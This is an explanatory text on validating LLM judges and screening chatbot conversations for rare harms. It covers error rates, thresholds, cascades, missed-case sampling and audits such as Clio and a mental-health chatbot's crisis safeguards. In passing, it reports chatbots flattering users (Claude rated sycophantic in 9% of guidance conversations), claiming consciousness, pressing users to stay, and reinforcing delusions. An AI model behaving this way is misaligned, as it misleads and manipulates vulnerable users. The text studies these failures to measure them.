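The six models are obsolete, but judges in a larger trial still failed more often than they passed. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their test is for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the panel's disagreement rises. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used whichever of five prompting techniques suited it best. The higher figure may be somewhat generous,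 since five attempts give a judge more chances to pass.

Omar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. This makes it much harder for a judge to pass the test by never flagging anything. In the example with one harmful conversation in 100, replacing one of three unanimous experts with such a judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.5. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but they recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement among the annotators for a judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority group among the annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

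### Where judges and experts part

A study from Rwanda shows how much a judge's performance can vary between criteria. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions of the kind that community health workers ask when they need clinical advice, answered by five language models and local clinicians. Six Rwandan doctors rated the answers in a random 524 query–response pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two doctors rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart. The researchers dropped the 18 pairs on which the doctors couldn't resolve their differences.

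Five LLM judges scored the same answers using the same rubric, with four examples of human scores in the prompt. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8. Combining the judges into a weighted jury raised the best result to only 5 criteria.

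Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare only average scores. A judge could have the right average and still give the high scores to the wrong answers. The item-by-item figures suggest this happened often. Averaged over all pairs of raters, kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between a judge and a doctor. Repeated runs of the same judge had a kappa of 0.90. An evaluator with no ratings from doctors would have seen only that the judges were highly consistent and agreed with each other better than people do.

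The judges did worst on demographic bias, or unfair treatment based on traits such as age, sex or ethnicity. Nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score, including answers in which the doctors saw possible bias. On this criterion, the judges behaved much like the program that never flags anything. No jury could fix this, because averaging five near-perfect scores gives another near-perfect score.

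The doctors were an imperfect reference because they tended to give higher scores to answers written by people, which Williams and colleagues treat as a bias. The study can't show who was right when a judge and the doctors disagreed. The researchers used one fairly simple prompt and didn't try to improve it. They think adding Rwandan clinical guidelines or examples with explanations might narrow the gap. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

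Other medical studies have been more encouraging. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini came close to human evaluators when scoring clinical summaries. Its intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores in which 1 is perfect, was 0.82 (interval 0.77 to 0.85). Williams and colleagues also point to HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria. For each HealthBench case, doctors had written specific requirements, such as naming a drug and its dose, and the judge only had to mark them as met or not met. This probably explains an important part of the difference, because checking for a stated dose takes much less medical and local knowledge than deciding whether advice suits a rural clinic in Rwanda.

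Evaluating one answer in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, cost about $0.12 with Claude, the most expensive judge, and $9.17 with a doctor, a 75-fold difference. At those prices, judging the company's 100,000 conversations would cost about $12,000 with Claude and $917,000 with one doctor. Having two doctors rate a validation sample of 1,200 would add about $22,000 to Claude's cost. The total would be under 4% of the cost of having one doctor rate everything, so expense is not a good reason to leave the judge untested.

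The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал (2026) describes a project led by the University of Cambridge that used somewhat newer judges. Versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Agreement with the lecturers' marks was 63% at Cambridge but only 35% at Manchester Metropolitan, so a validation sample from Cambridge alone would have greatly overstated agreement at Manchester Metropolitan.

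The models also pulled marks towards the middle. The AI typically gave a few points less to an essay that a lecturer had marked at 75, a solid first-class mark, and a few points more to one marked at 50. These errors partly cancel in the average, so a university could find that the AI's average mark was about right even though it was underrating the best students and overrating the weakest. The models also rewarded length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences more than the lecturers did.

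Some of this pull would probably appear with a second human marker too. An essay that gets 75 from one lecturer has, on average, been marked a little generously, so another lecturer would tend to mark it slightly lower. To find out how much of the effect comes from the AI, the evaluator needs a second lecturer to mark the same essays blind, and can then compare how far the AI's marks and the second lecturer's marks move towards the middle.

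## Screening a large collection for patterns

A judge can be much less accurate than the experts and still save them a great deal of reading. The company has 100,000 conversations, and its experts may have time to read about a thousand. A screen uses the judge to choose which conversations the experts read.

### The steps of a screen

1. Define the pattern. The criterion can be the one the experts used, or a slightly broader one, since people will read what the screen turns up.
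2. Run a cheap filter over the whole collection to remove conversations that almost certainly don't show the pattern, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet. The filter may be a keyword search, a small classifier or a small language model.
3. Run the judge on the rest. A grade from 1 to 10 is more useful here than a yes or no, because the company can then move the cut-off without running the judge again.
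4. Set a threshold, the grade at which a conversation counts as flagged.
5. Group the flagged conversations by similarity. Usually a language model summarises each one in a sentence, a second model turns each summary into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), and a clustering algorithm gathers the summaries whose numbers are close together.
6. Have people read a random sample from each group.
7. Revise the criterion and run the screen again.

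Grouping helps because false alarms often have a common cause. The company might find a group of 300 conversations in which the chatbot helps someone plan to leave a violent partner. If the readers sample 20 of these and find them all harmless, the criterion probably needs an exception for such cases. Up to about 14% of the group could still be harmful, though. Adding the exception also changes the judge's error rates, so the company needs a new validation sample.

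A screen like this can be useful even if the judge cannot certify a rate. If an expert reads a conversation in which the chatbot tells a user to stop speaking to her sister, the company knows that this happened, because the conversation itself is the evidence, regardless of how it was found.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) reports a test of Nemotron-3-Super, a large language model, on 898 conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. People had already labelled the conversations. The model flagged 101 of the 202 toxic ones and none of the 696 others. Every flag was right, which makes it an excellent judge for collecting examples of toxicity. But it is a poor guide to how common toxicity is, because it missed half the toxic conversations and its raw rate of 11% is therefore half the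 true figure.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In the company's collection, where 1% of conversations are harmful, 900 of the judge's 3,870 flags are real, or 23%. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds that a flag is real = odds before judging × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The collection has 1 harmful conversation for every 99 harmless ones. The judge is 30 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one (0.90 / 0.03), so there are 30 real flags for every 99 false ones. If specificity rises from 97% to 99.7%, the judge is 300 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation (0.90 / 0.003), so there are 300 real flags for every 99 false ones, and 75% of flags are real. In a collection of 100,000 conversations, this 2.7-point gain reduces false alarms from 2,970 to 297.

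| Base rate | Share of flags that are real, specificity 97% | Share of flags that are real, specificity 99.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 97% |
| 1% | 23% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

(Sensitivity is 90% throughout.)

Each time the pattern becomes ten times rarer, the judge must raise about a tenth as many false alarms to keep the same share of its flags correct. Better sensitivity barely increases that share. If the company's judge caught all 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 900, it would rise only from 23% to 25%.

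The company could raise specificity by rewriting the criterion after reading the groups, or by giving the 3,870 flagged conversations to a second judge with a more detailed prompt. If the second judge rejected nine in ten of the false alarms and kept every real case, the two judges together would reach a specificity of 99.7%.

The share of flags that are real takes the least work to check of all the judge's error measures. Suppose experts read 200 randomly chosen flags and find that 47 are real. The 95% interval for the share is 18% to 30%, so the 3,870 flags contain at least about 700 harmful conversations. That minimum depends on the experts' accuracy and on random sampling, and would hold even if the judge were very inaccurate, but it doesn't limit the number of harmful conversations the judge missed. If the experts read the same number of conversations from every group, they also need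 to weight the results by group size.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold raises specificity, but it usually lowers sensitivity too. Here are three thresholds the company might choose, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
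| Strict | 70% | 99.7% | 700 | 297 | 70% | 83 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 97% | 900 | 2,970 | 23% | 323 hours |
| Loose | 97% | 90% | 970 | 9,900 | 9% | 906 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 200 more cases and adds 2,673 false alarms, about 13 per extra case. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds another 70 cases and adds 6,930 false alarms, or 99 per extra case. The loose threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. At five minutes each, 99 false alarms take a little over eight hours to read. A company that wants to help users in danger might be willing to spend a day on each extra case, and it would also want a two-stage audit of what the screen didn't flag. If the company only wanted to know what kinds of problem exist, the extra reading would waste its experts' time.

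If the company knew the probability *p* that a given conversation was harmful, it could apply the rule directly and flag the conversation whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The company should estimate *p* from its validation sample, by working out how often conversations with each grade are really harmful, rather than rely on the judge's stated confidence. When Rahman and colleagues asked their judge to rate its confidence out of ten, it gave high numbers even when it was wrong. Flagging every label with a confidence of 7 or less would have caught none of its mistakes.

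False alarms can also do more than take up reading time. If the company suspended accounts automatically, a false alarm would punish an innocent user, so the same judge would need a much stricter threshold.

The choice of threshold often depends on how much the reviewers have time to read. If they can read only 1,000 conversations, the strict threshold gives them 997, including 700 real cases. A random 1,000 of the middle threshold's flags would include about 233 real cases. However, experts who read only the top grades see the most blatant cases and may never learn that subtler ones exist, so it makes sense to reserve about a tenth of the reading for flags with lower grades.

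### Cascades

A cheap filter followed by a judge is called a *cascade*. Suppose the company's filter removes 80% of all conversations but keeps 95% of the harmful ones. The judge then costs 80% less to run. If the filter and the judge miss cases independently, the cascade's sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

The filter also raises the base rate among the conversations passed to the judge from 1% to 4.75%. This would raise the share of real flags to 60% if the judge's false alarm rate were the same on spreadsheet questions as on family quarrels. More likely, most of its false alarms come from conversations that resemble the pattern, which the filter keeps. If the filter kept all 2,970 false alarms, only 22% of flags would be real, slightly worse than with no filter.

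In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage cascade at Microsoft. It screened chatbot replies for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely, or promising always to agree. The first stage used a simple statistical classifier for each behaviour, applied to embeddings of the replies. The researchers set each threshold as high as they could while catching at least 90% of cases in a development set. The second stage was an LLM judge, usually a version of GPT-5.4, which gave three verdicts and took the majority. The cascade flagged a reply only if both stages did.

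On test replies that one person had labelled, precision (the share of flags that are real) averaged 80% for the judge alone and 86% for the cascade across the eight behaviours. Sensitivity fell only slightly, from 78% to 76%, while the cascade made 73% fewer calls to the judge. On WildChat, a large public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first stage cut the calls by 97.1%, because few replies there resembled the behaviours.

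The researchers then tried their detectors on 177 replies from real conversations in which chatbots had shown behaviour linked to delusions. They tested each reply for eight behaviours, which made 1,416 possible verdicts. At least one of the four detectors they compared flagged a behaviour in 91 of these, and people checked all 91. Precision was 88.4% for the judge and 96.6% for the cascade, though both figures are rough because there were so few flags.

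Nobody checked the other 1,325 verdicts, so Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate sensitivity. The 91 would include cases that one detector missed and another caught, but not cases that all four missed. Labelling all 1,416 would have allowed them to calculate sensitivity for this small set. Without those labels, the judge's 88.4% is compatible with having found nearly every case or only a small fraction of them. The check also can't show how common the behaviours are.

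A precision of 96.6% also doesn't carry over to other conversations. When people checked a sample of 100 flags on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, the cascade's precision averaged about 76% over six behaviours, with wide intervals. The judge on its own flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies as claiming a physical body. Most of these contained stage directions between asterisks, the usual way of narrating an action in role-play. It's debatable whether narrating an action such as a hug counts as claiming a body. The researchers had excluded role-play when they generated their training examples, so anyone screening companion chatbots would have to decide this and rewrite the criterion before using the 26.7% figure.

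One set of figures in the study looks wrong. On about 10,000 replies from WildChat, the cascade flagged 1.5% and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge also flags it, so its rate shouldn't be higher than the judge's. Separate runs of the judge would differ a little, but a difference of almost four times is unlikely, so neither rate is safe to quote.

### Choosing which labels people check

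Researchers can also screen for the judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues wanted to label 124,757 GitHub conversations as toxic or not, using a small model, Ministral, as the judge. In a single call, Ministral gave a label and eight scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) then used the scores to predict which labels were wrong.

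The random forest was trained on the same 898 labelled conversations on which Nemotron missed half the toxic ones. In cross-validation on those conversations, it caught 69% of Ministral's mistakes, and 68% of the labels it flagged were mistakes. More obvious methods did much worse. Flagging labels on which Ministral was less than fully confident caught at most 14% of the mistakes, and flagging labels on which another language model gave a different answer caught 5%.

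On the full collection, the random forest flagged 1,874 conversations, or 1.5%. Two of the researchers read them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels. In 155 of these cases, Ministral had labeled a toxic conversation harmless. The corrections raised the number of conversations labeled toxic from 805 to 946.

Only 9% of these flags were real mistakes, compared with 68% in cross-validation. Much of the drop came from the lower rate of mistakes in the full collection. Ministral had mislabelled about 9% of the 898 conversations, many of which were toxic, but the researchers estimate that it mislabelled only about 0.24% of the full collection. The 16 hours were still worthwhile, since mistakes were more than 80 times as common among the flagged conversations as among the rest. The corrections also changed one of the study's findings, making the link between toxicity and discussion length 2.5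 times as strong.

The researchers then checked a random sample of what the random forest had not flagged, a step many others leave out. They drew 4,800 conversations that Ministral had labelled non-toxic and 200 it had labelled toxic. Four of the 4,800 were toxic, and seven of the 200 were not.

Rahman and colleagues call the first result a false-negative rate of 0.083%, with an interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. This is the share of *non-toxic labels* that are wrong, and it would be tiny for almost any method because almost all the conversations are harmless. The share of *toxic conversations* that the whole procedure missed is much larger. About 122,000 unflagged conversations had a non-toxic label, and if the same error rate of four in 4,800 applies to them, about 100 were toxic. The procedure correctly labelled roughly 920 toxic conversations, so it missed about one in ten, with an interval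 from about 3% to 22%. The overall accuracy of 99.90% is also high largely because so few conversations are toxic, since calling every conversation non-toxic would score about 99.2%.

Missing one in ten is still a good result for so little reading. By the same calculation, Ministral alone missed about a quarter. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the reviewers saw Ministral's label and explanation as they read, which could have biased them toward its answer.

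### How AI developers screen their own traffic

AI companies have far more conversations than any of these researchers, but privacy promises limit who may read them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to work within those limits (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups the summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. For ordinary research, analysts see only groups above a minimum size. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

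Clio can reveal a pattern that no judge would find by reading one conversation at a time. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Authorised staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Safety staff may read the conversations behind a suspicious group, and Anthropic does not act against accounts based on the groupings alone.

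Clio went through more checks than most such systems. People compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. On roughly 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. On a second artificial set about harmful topics, the figure was 84%, although Tamkin and colleagues think poor test conversations explain part of the difference.

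The usage shares that Anthropic published from Clio are the sizes of the groups Clio found. Web and app development, for example, made up more than 10% of conversations. A few misplaced conversations matter little for a topic that common, but they could matter a lot for rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads that need further validation. They also warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent and will miss a single extreme case because it detects only groups.

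The researchers also used Clio to examine Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude scored how concerning each conversation was, and they looked for groups of conversations where its scores and the classifiers disagreed. This exposed some obvious false alarms, including statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters that a classifier had flagged as harmful. The comparison treated Claude's scores as ground truth. Those scores had correlated well with people's (0.84) on the 200 conversations, but Claude and a classifier can both miss the same harmful conversations, which would then not show up as disagreements.

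*Who's in Charge?* used Clio to search 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowering ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered these down to 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on seven scales, from none to severe. It found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the full collection, or about 1,140 conversations.

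In the human check on 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as the labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure suggests that gross errors are rare, but it doesn't show that the severe rate is accurate. If the labeller rates a conversation "moderate" and Opus rates it "severe", they are within one level of each other, but the conversation wrongly counts towards the 0.076%.

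Nobody compared the Haiku filter with human labels. The researchers ran it and Opus on 5,000 conversations that users had given feedback on, and the filter dropped 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. That figure excludes cases that Opus also missed. The filter dropped 78% of the feedback conversations but 93% of the main sample, so the share of serious cases it dropped in the main sample could be quite different.

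The published rates are uncorrected, and their 95% intervals account only for sampling variation, not for mistakes by Opus. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the filtered conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, enough to account for nearly the whole 0.076%. There is no evidence that Opus did this, but a check of 50 conversations couldn't rule it out, because even if Opus made no such mistake in 50 random harmless conversations, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

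The paper suggests that it probably underestimates how many conversations involve a user who had acted on a distorted belief or come to regret an action, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. That is plausible, but false alarms raise the estimate, and for something this rare they could easily outnumber the missed cases. The claim that such cases exist is better supported, since the researchers examined a handful of them in the feedback data.

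Other published rates are even lower. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages could produce the same rate even if no messages showed these signs.

Later work at Anthropic has applied the method to more common behaviour. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew a random sample of a million conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier marked 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, meaning that Claude flattered the user or gave way too easily. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A few false alarms matter less when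 rates are this high, but the gaps between topics could partly reflect differences in the classifier's error rate.

Anthropic has also let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run such studies. Each group used a tool called Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic released the combined figures from each project. The groups chose their own research questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. Anthropic says answers to multiple-choice questions are "simply tallied". A percentage taken straight from those tallies is therefore a raw judge rate, and estimating the true rate from it requires human labels on a sample of the same conversations.

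## Sending high-stakes cases to experts and bounding what was missed

A raw judge rate may be good enough for deciding what to investigate next, but not for deciding whether to contact a user who may be suicidal. A qualified person has to read that user's conversation first. Experts also have to read some of the conversations the judge did not flag, because otherwise the company can't know how many such users it missed.

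### Which cases need an expert

A case needs an expert when a mistake would do severe harm or be hard to undo. A suicidal user may die if the judge misses the risk, whereas putting a recipe question in the wrong category only makes a usage statistic slightly wrong.

Experts need to review flags for rare cases because most of those flags may be false, as with the company's judge, whose flags were right only 23% of the time. Experts also need to review cases that take specialist knowledge to recognise, such as a drug dose that is safe for most people but dangerous for somebody with kidney disease. Any decision about a particular person, such as suspending an account or calling for help, needs a human reader even when the judge's error rates are low, because those rates describe thousands of conversations and don't show whether the verdict on a particular one is right.

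Judges also misjudge how serious a case is. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and GPT-4o, an older model, rated how chatbots had responded to simulated users with varying risks of suicide. In 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the judge did not. In another 53 pairs (3.9%), only the judge rated it as high. These errors nearly cancel in an average, but a user in one of the 61 cases would still be at risk. The 4.5% is a share of all the pairs, so the judge must have underrated a larger share of the dangerous responses. Agreement was stronger when the simulated user was in imminent danger or spoke openly about it, which suggests that expert review is most needed when users express risk indirectly.

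### Rules for routing

Once the company has decided that a pattern is high-stakes, its experts should read the following.

- Every flag, starting with those where somebody may be in immediate danger.
- Every disputed verdict. A verdict is disputed if repeated runs of the judge disagree, or if the judge disagrees with another detector.
- A random sample of everything else.

If the experts can't review every flagged conversation, the company can raise the threshold, but it should then return the unread ones to the pool it randomly samples. Otherwise neither the expert review nor the random sample will cover those conversations, some of which are real cases.

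The random sample is the only item on the list that doesn't depend on a program detecting something. If a user hints at suicide and the judge misses the hint on all four runs, the conversation is neither flagged nor disputed, so it can reach an expert only through the random sample. The experts shouldn't know which conversations came from that sample, for the same reason they shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. Decisions about individuals need the same independent double reading and adjudication as reference labels.

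### The Ash audit

Ash is a chatbot for mental-health support. A separate safety classifier scans its conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and can trigger a standard safety response. Ash's own model can also give crisis resources, such as the American 988 crisis line. In 2026, researchers published an audit of these safeguards in 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the researchers work for the company that builds Ash.

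They drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times. One positive verdict was enough to flag a September conversation, while a December conversation needed three. Two clinical psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but the safety classifier had not.

| | September | December | Total |
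|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The safety classifier had therefore missed at least 80 conversations in which a user was at risk. In 77 of them Ash's own model gave crisis resources anyway. The psychologists agreed with each other on 332 conversations (97%), and a third rater settled the other 11. (That adds up to 343 rather than 344, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

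All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent, and the researchers call them edge cases. One user wrote only the letters "SH" in a final message. Another promised Ash that they would reach out to a person, but got no hotline number until two sessions later. The third calmed down while talking to Ash and later left a grateful comment. They had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days afterwards.

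The audit reports a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. This figure pools two thresholds, with rates of 3 in 576 (0.52%) under one and 0 in 224 under the other. The 800 also includes the judge's false alarms, so the researchers could have lowered the failure rate by making the judge flag more harmless conversations.

Dividing by the 80 confirmed cases is more useful and gives a failure rate of 3.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. That is still not Ash's failure rate for all users at risk, because the classifier had missed all 80. The judge and the classifier both flagged another 456 conversations, and nobody checked how many of those were real cases. If all 456 were real and led to crisis resources, the failure rate would be 3 in 536, or about 0.6%.

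The two thresholds also help show whether disputed verdicts are worth reviewing. Only 16% of the conversations the psychologists read under the loose threshold were real cases, compared with 51% under the strict one, but all three failures turned up under the loose threshold. The thresholds were applied to batches from different months, so it isn't certain that the strict one would have missed those failures.

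None of these figures covers cases the judge missed. The audit's discussion gives a false negative rate of 0 in 20,000 for suicide risk, but the psychologists read only 344 of the 20,000. Elsewhere the researchers correctly call their estimate a lower bound.

The judge's prompt may have made misses more likely. It described false alarms as deeply harmful, which makes sense for a live system that interrupts a distressed user. In an audit, a false alarm only takes two psychologists a few minutes to review. The prompt also included a line saying that the safety system had not flagged the conversation. This was untrue for hundreds of conversations and could have made the judge more likely to answer no.

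The audit's best evidence comes from a different sample, 600 conversations drawn at random from all of Ash's traffic. Clinicians read them blind and found six in which the user was at risk. The judge had flagged all six, along with 5 of the 594 others, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 99.2%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

### The rule of three

Six out of six is a perfect score, but a much worse system could have achieved it by luck. To find out how much worse, suppose a share *p* of all conversations are failures, in which a user is at risk and gets no crisis resources. A random conversation is then free of failure with probability 1 − p, and a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures with probability

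(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit it to the statistician Hanley and urge surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. For a sample of 30, it gives an upper bound of 10%, while the exact formula gives 9.5%.

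With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper limit on Ash's failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But Ash could fail only in conversations with users at risk, which made up 1% of the sample, so a 0.5% failure rate across all conversations would mean failing half of those users. In the 20,000 conversations of the main audit, the same rate would mean 100 failures, but the researchers found three.

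A user at risk needs to know how often Ash fails people like them, and for that question *n* is 6. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. If Ash failed 39% of users at risk, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge, which also got six out of six. Its sensitivity could be as low as 61% by this calculation, yet the audit gives a 95% interval of 54% to 100%. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains the difference. Statistical software normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of an interval. When there are no failures, the true failure rate can't fall below the interval's lower end of zero, so only the upper end can be wrong and the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence. The audit's 54% is therefore a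 more cautious limit than the 61%.

To show that Ash fails fewer than 5% of users at risk, clinicians would need to see 59 real cases in a row without a failure. If 1% of conversations are real cases, they would have to read about 5,900 random conversations to find that many. The December batch had 35 cases and no failures, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. That range includes September's rate of 7% (3 of 45), so the December result doesn't show that Ash improved. Both batches also contain only cases the judge found.

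A reasonable objection to reporting upper limits at all is that using them to be cautious may backfire in later decisions, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. For example, a crisis service that planned for 500 failures in every 100,000 conversations, because the upper limit was 0.5%, might take staff away from people who needed them more. The paper recommends starting from an *informative prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what people already know about the rate, and updating it with the sample. Deliberately vague priors are unsuitable because different ones can lead to conflicting recommendations. With no failures in six cases, the expected failure rate is 12.5% under one standard vague prior (the uniform) and 7% under another (the Jeffreys).

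That is good advice for planning, but it works less well for certifying a safety claim, because anyone who doubts the prior can reject the result, and a developer's prior about its own product will probably be too optimistic. The upper limit depends only on the random sample and the experts' labels.

### Sizing a missed-case sample

The company's judge missed 100 harmful conversations among the 96,130 it did not flag. Here is what the company could learn from a missed-case sample, assuming experts have read every flagged conversation and confirmed the 900 real cases among them.

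| Unflagged conversations read | Hours at 5 minutes each | Chance that the sample contains no missed case | Upper limit on missed cases if it contains none | Lowest sensitivity this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 73% | 961 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 83 | 35% | 288 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 4% | 96 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | almost 0% | 10 | 99% |

A company that reads 300 conversations will probably find no missed cases, which shows only that its judge catches at least about half of the harmful conversations. The 3,000 row illustrates the remaining 5% of doubt. If the judge had missed 100 cases, the company would still have about a 4% chance of finding none in 3,000 conversations and wrongly concluding that the judge had missed at most 96.

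Showing that a rate is very low requires a very large sample. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, experts would have to read about 30,000 and find no harmful ones. Even if the true rate were half that, at 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain at least one harmful conversation roughly four times in five. The company could still report an upper limit, but it would rise from about 3/n, where n is the sample size, to 4.7/n with one harmful conversation and 6.3/n with two. With one, the sample would have to be about 47,000 to support the same claim.

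All of this assumes the experts recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 90%, the upper limits on missed cases rise by about a ninth.

Experts can find missed cases with less reading if they use the judge's grades to decide where to look. With the invented thresholds used earlier, 70 of the 100 missed cases are among the 7,000 conversations just below the cut-off. A random sample of 300 from those 7,000 would contain about three missed cases, and would contain none only about 5% of the time. Reading this sample first is the quickest way to learn what kind of case the judge misses. The other 30 missed cases are among the remaining 89,130 unflagged conversations, so the company needs a separate sample from those to estimate the total number missed.

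A small sample can be enough to show that a screen misses cases. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), researchers picked out the mental-health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, using an LLM screen only to suggest candidates and leaving the decisions to clinicians. From concealed controls, they estimate that roughly 6% of the excluded conversations had some mental-health content, by a liberal standard. At that rate, a random sample of 50 excluded conversations would contain at least one miss 95% of the time. The researchers then went back for the clearest misses, but say that some may remain unrecovered.

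Lawyers face the same problem when software helps them search a huge set of documents for the ones relevant to a case. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile *elusion*. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field became oddly fixated on samples of 2,399 documents because they are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That is far too coarse for a rare harm, since two percent of the company's unflagged conversations would be more than 1,900, or 19 times as many as the judge missed.

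Teams running such reviews often *accept on zero*, which means they stop when a random sample of the unreviewed documents contains nothing relevant. If the sample does contain something, they use it to retrain the software, continue the review and later draw a new sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this is biased, because a team that keeps testing until it passes is more likely to stop on a lucky sample. Suppose the company draws 300 unflagged conversations and, each time it finds a case, makes a change to the prompt that achieves nothing and draws again. It has a 98% chance of getting a clean sample within three attempts, with all 100 cases still missing. The company should fix the sample size in advance and report every sample it draws. It should use the last sample to certify the result only if it had planned for several attempts and made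 each one stricter.

### Expert assessment in system cards

AI developers also rely on experts when they assess whether a new model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish the results in a *system card*, a document that describes a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists several sources of evidence for these assessments, including automated tests, uplift trials (which compare how well people do a task with and without the model) and red teaming (in which outside experts probe the model for dangerous help). The contents of the company's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also list automated tests, expert red teaming and two uplift trials.

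The hardest question is whether a model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. No automated test measures this directly.

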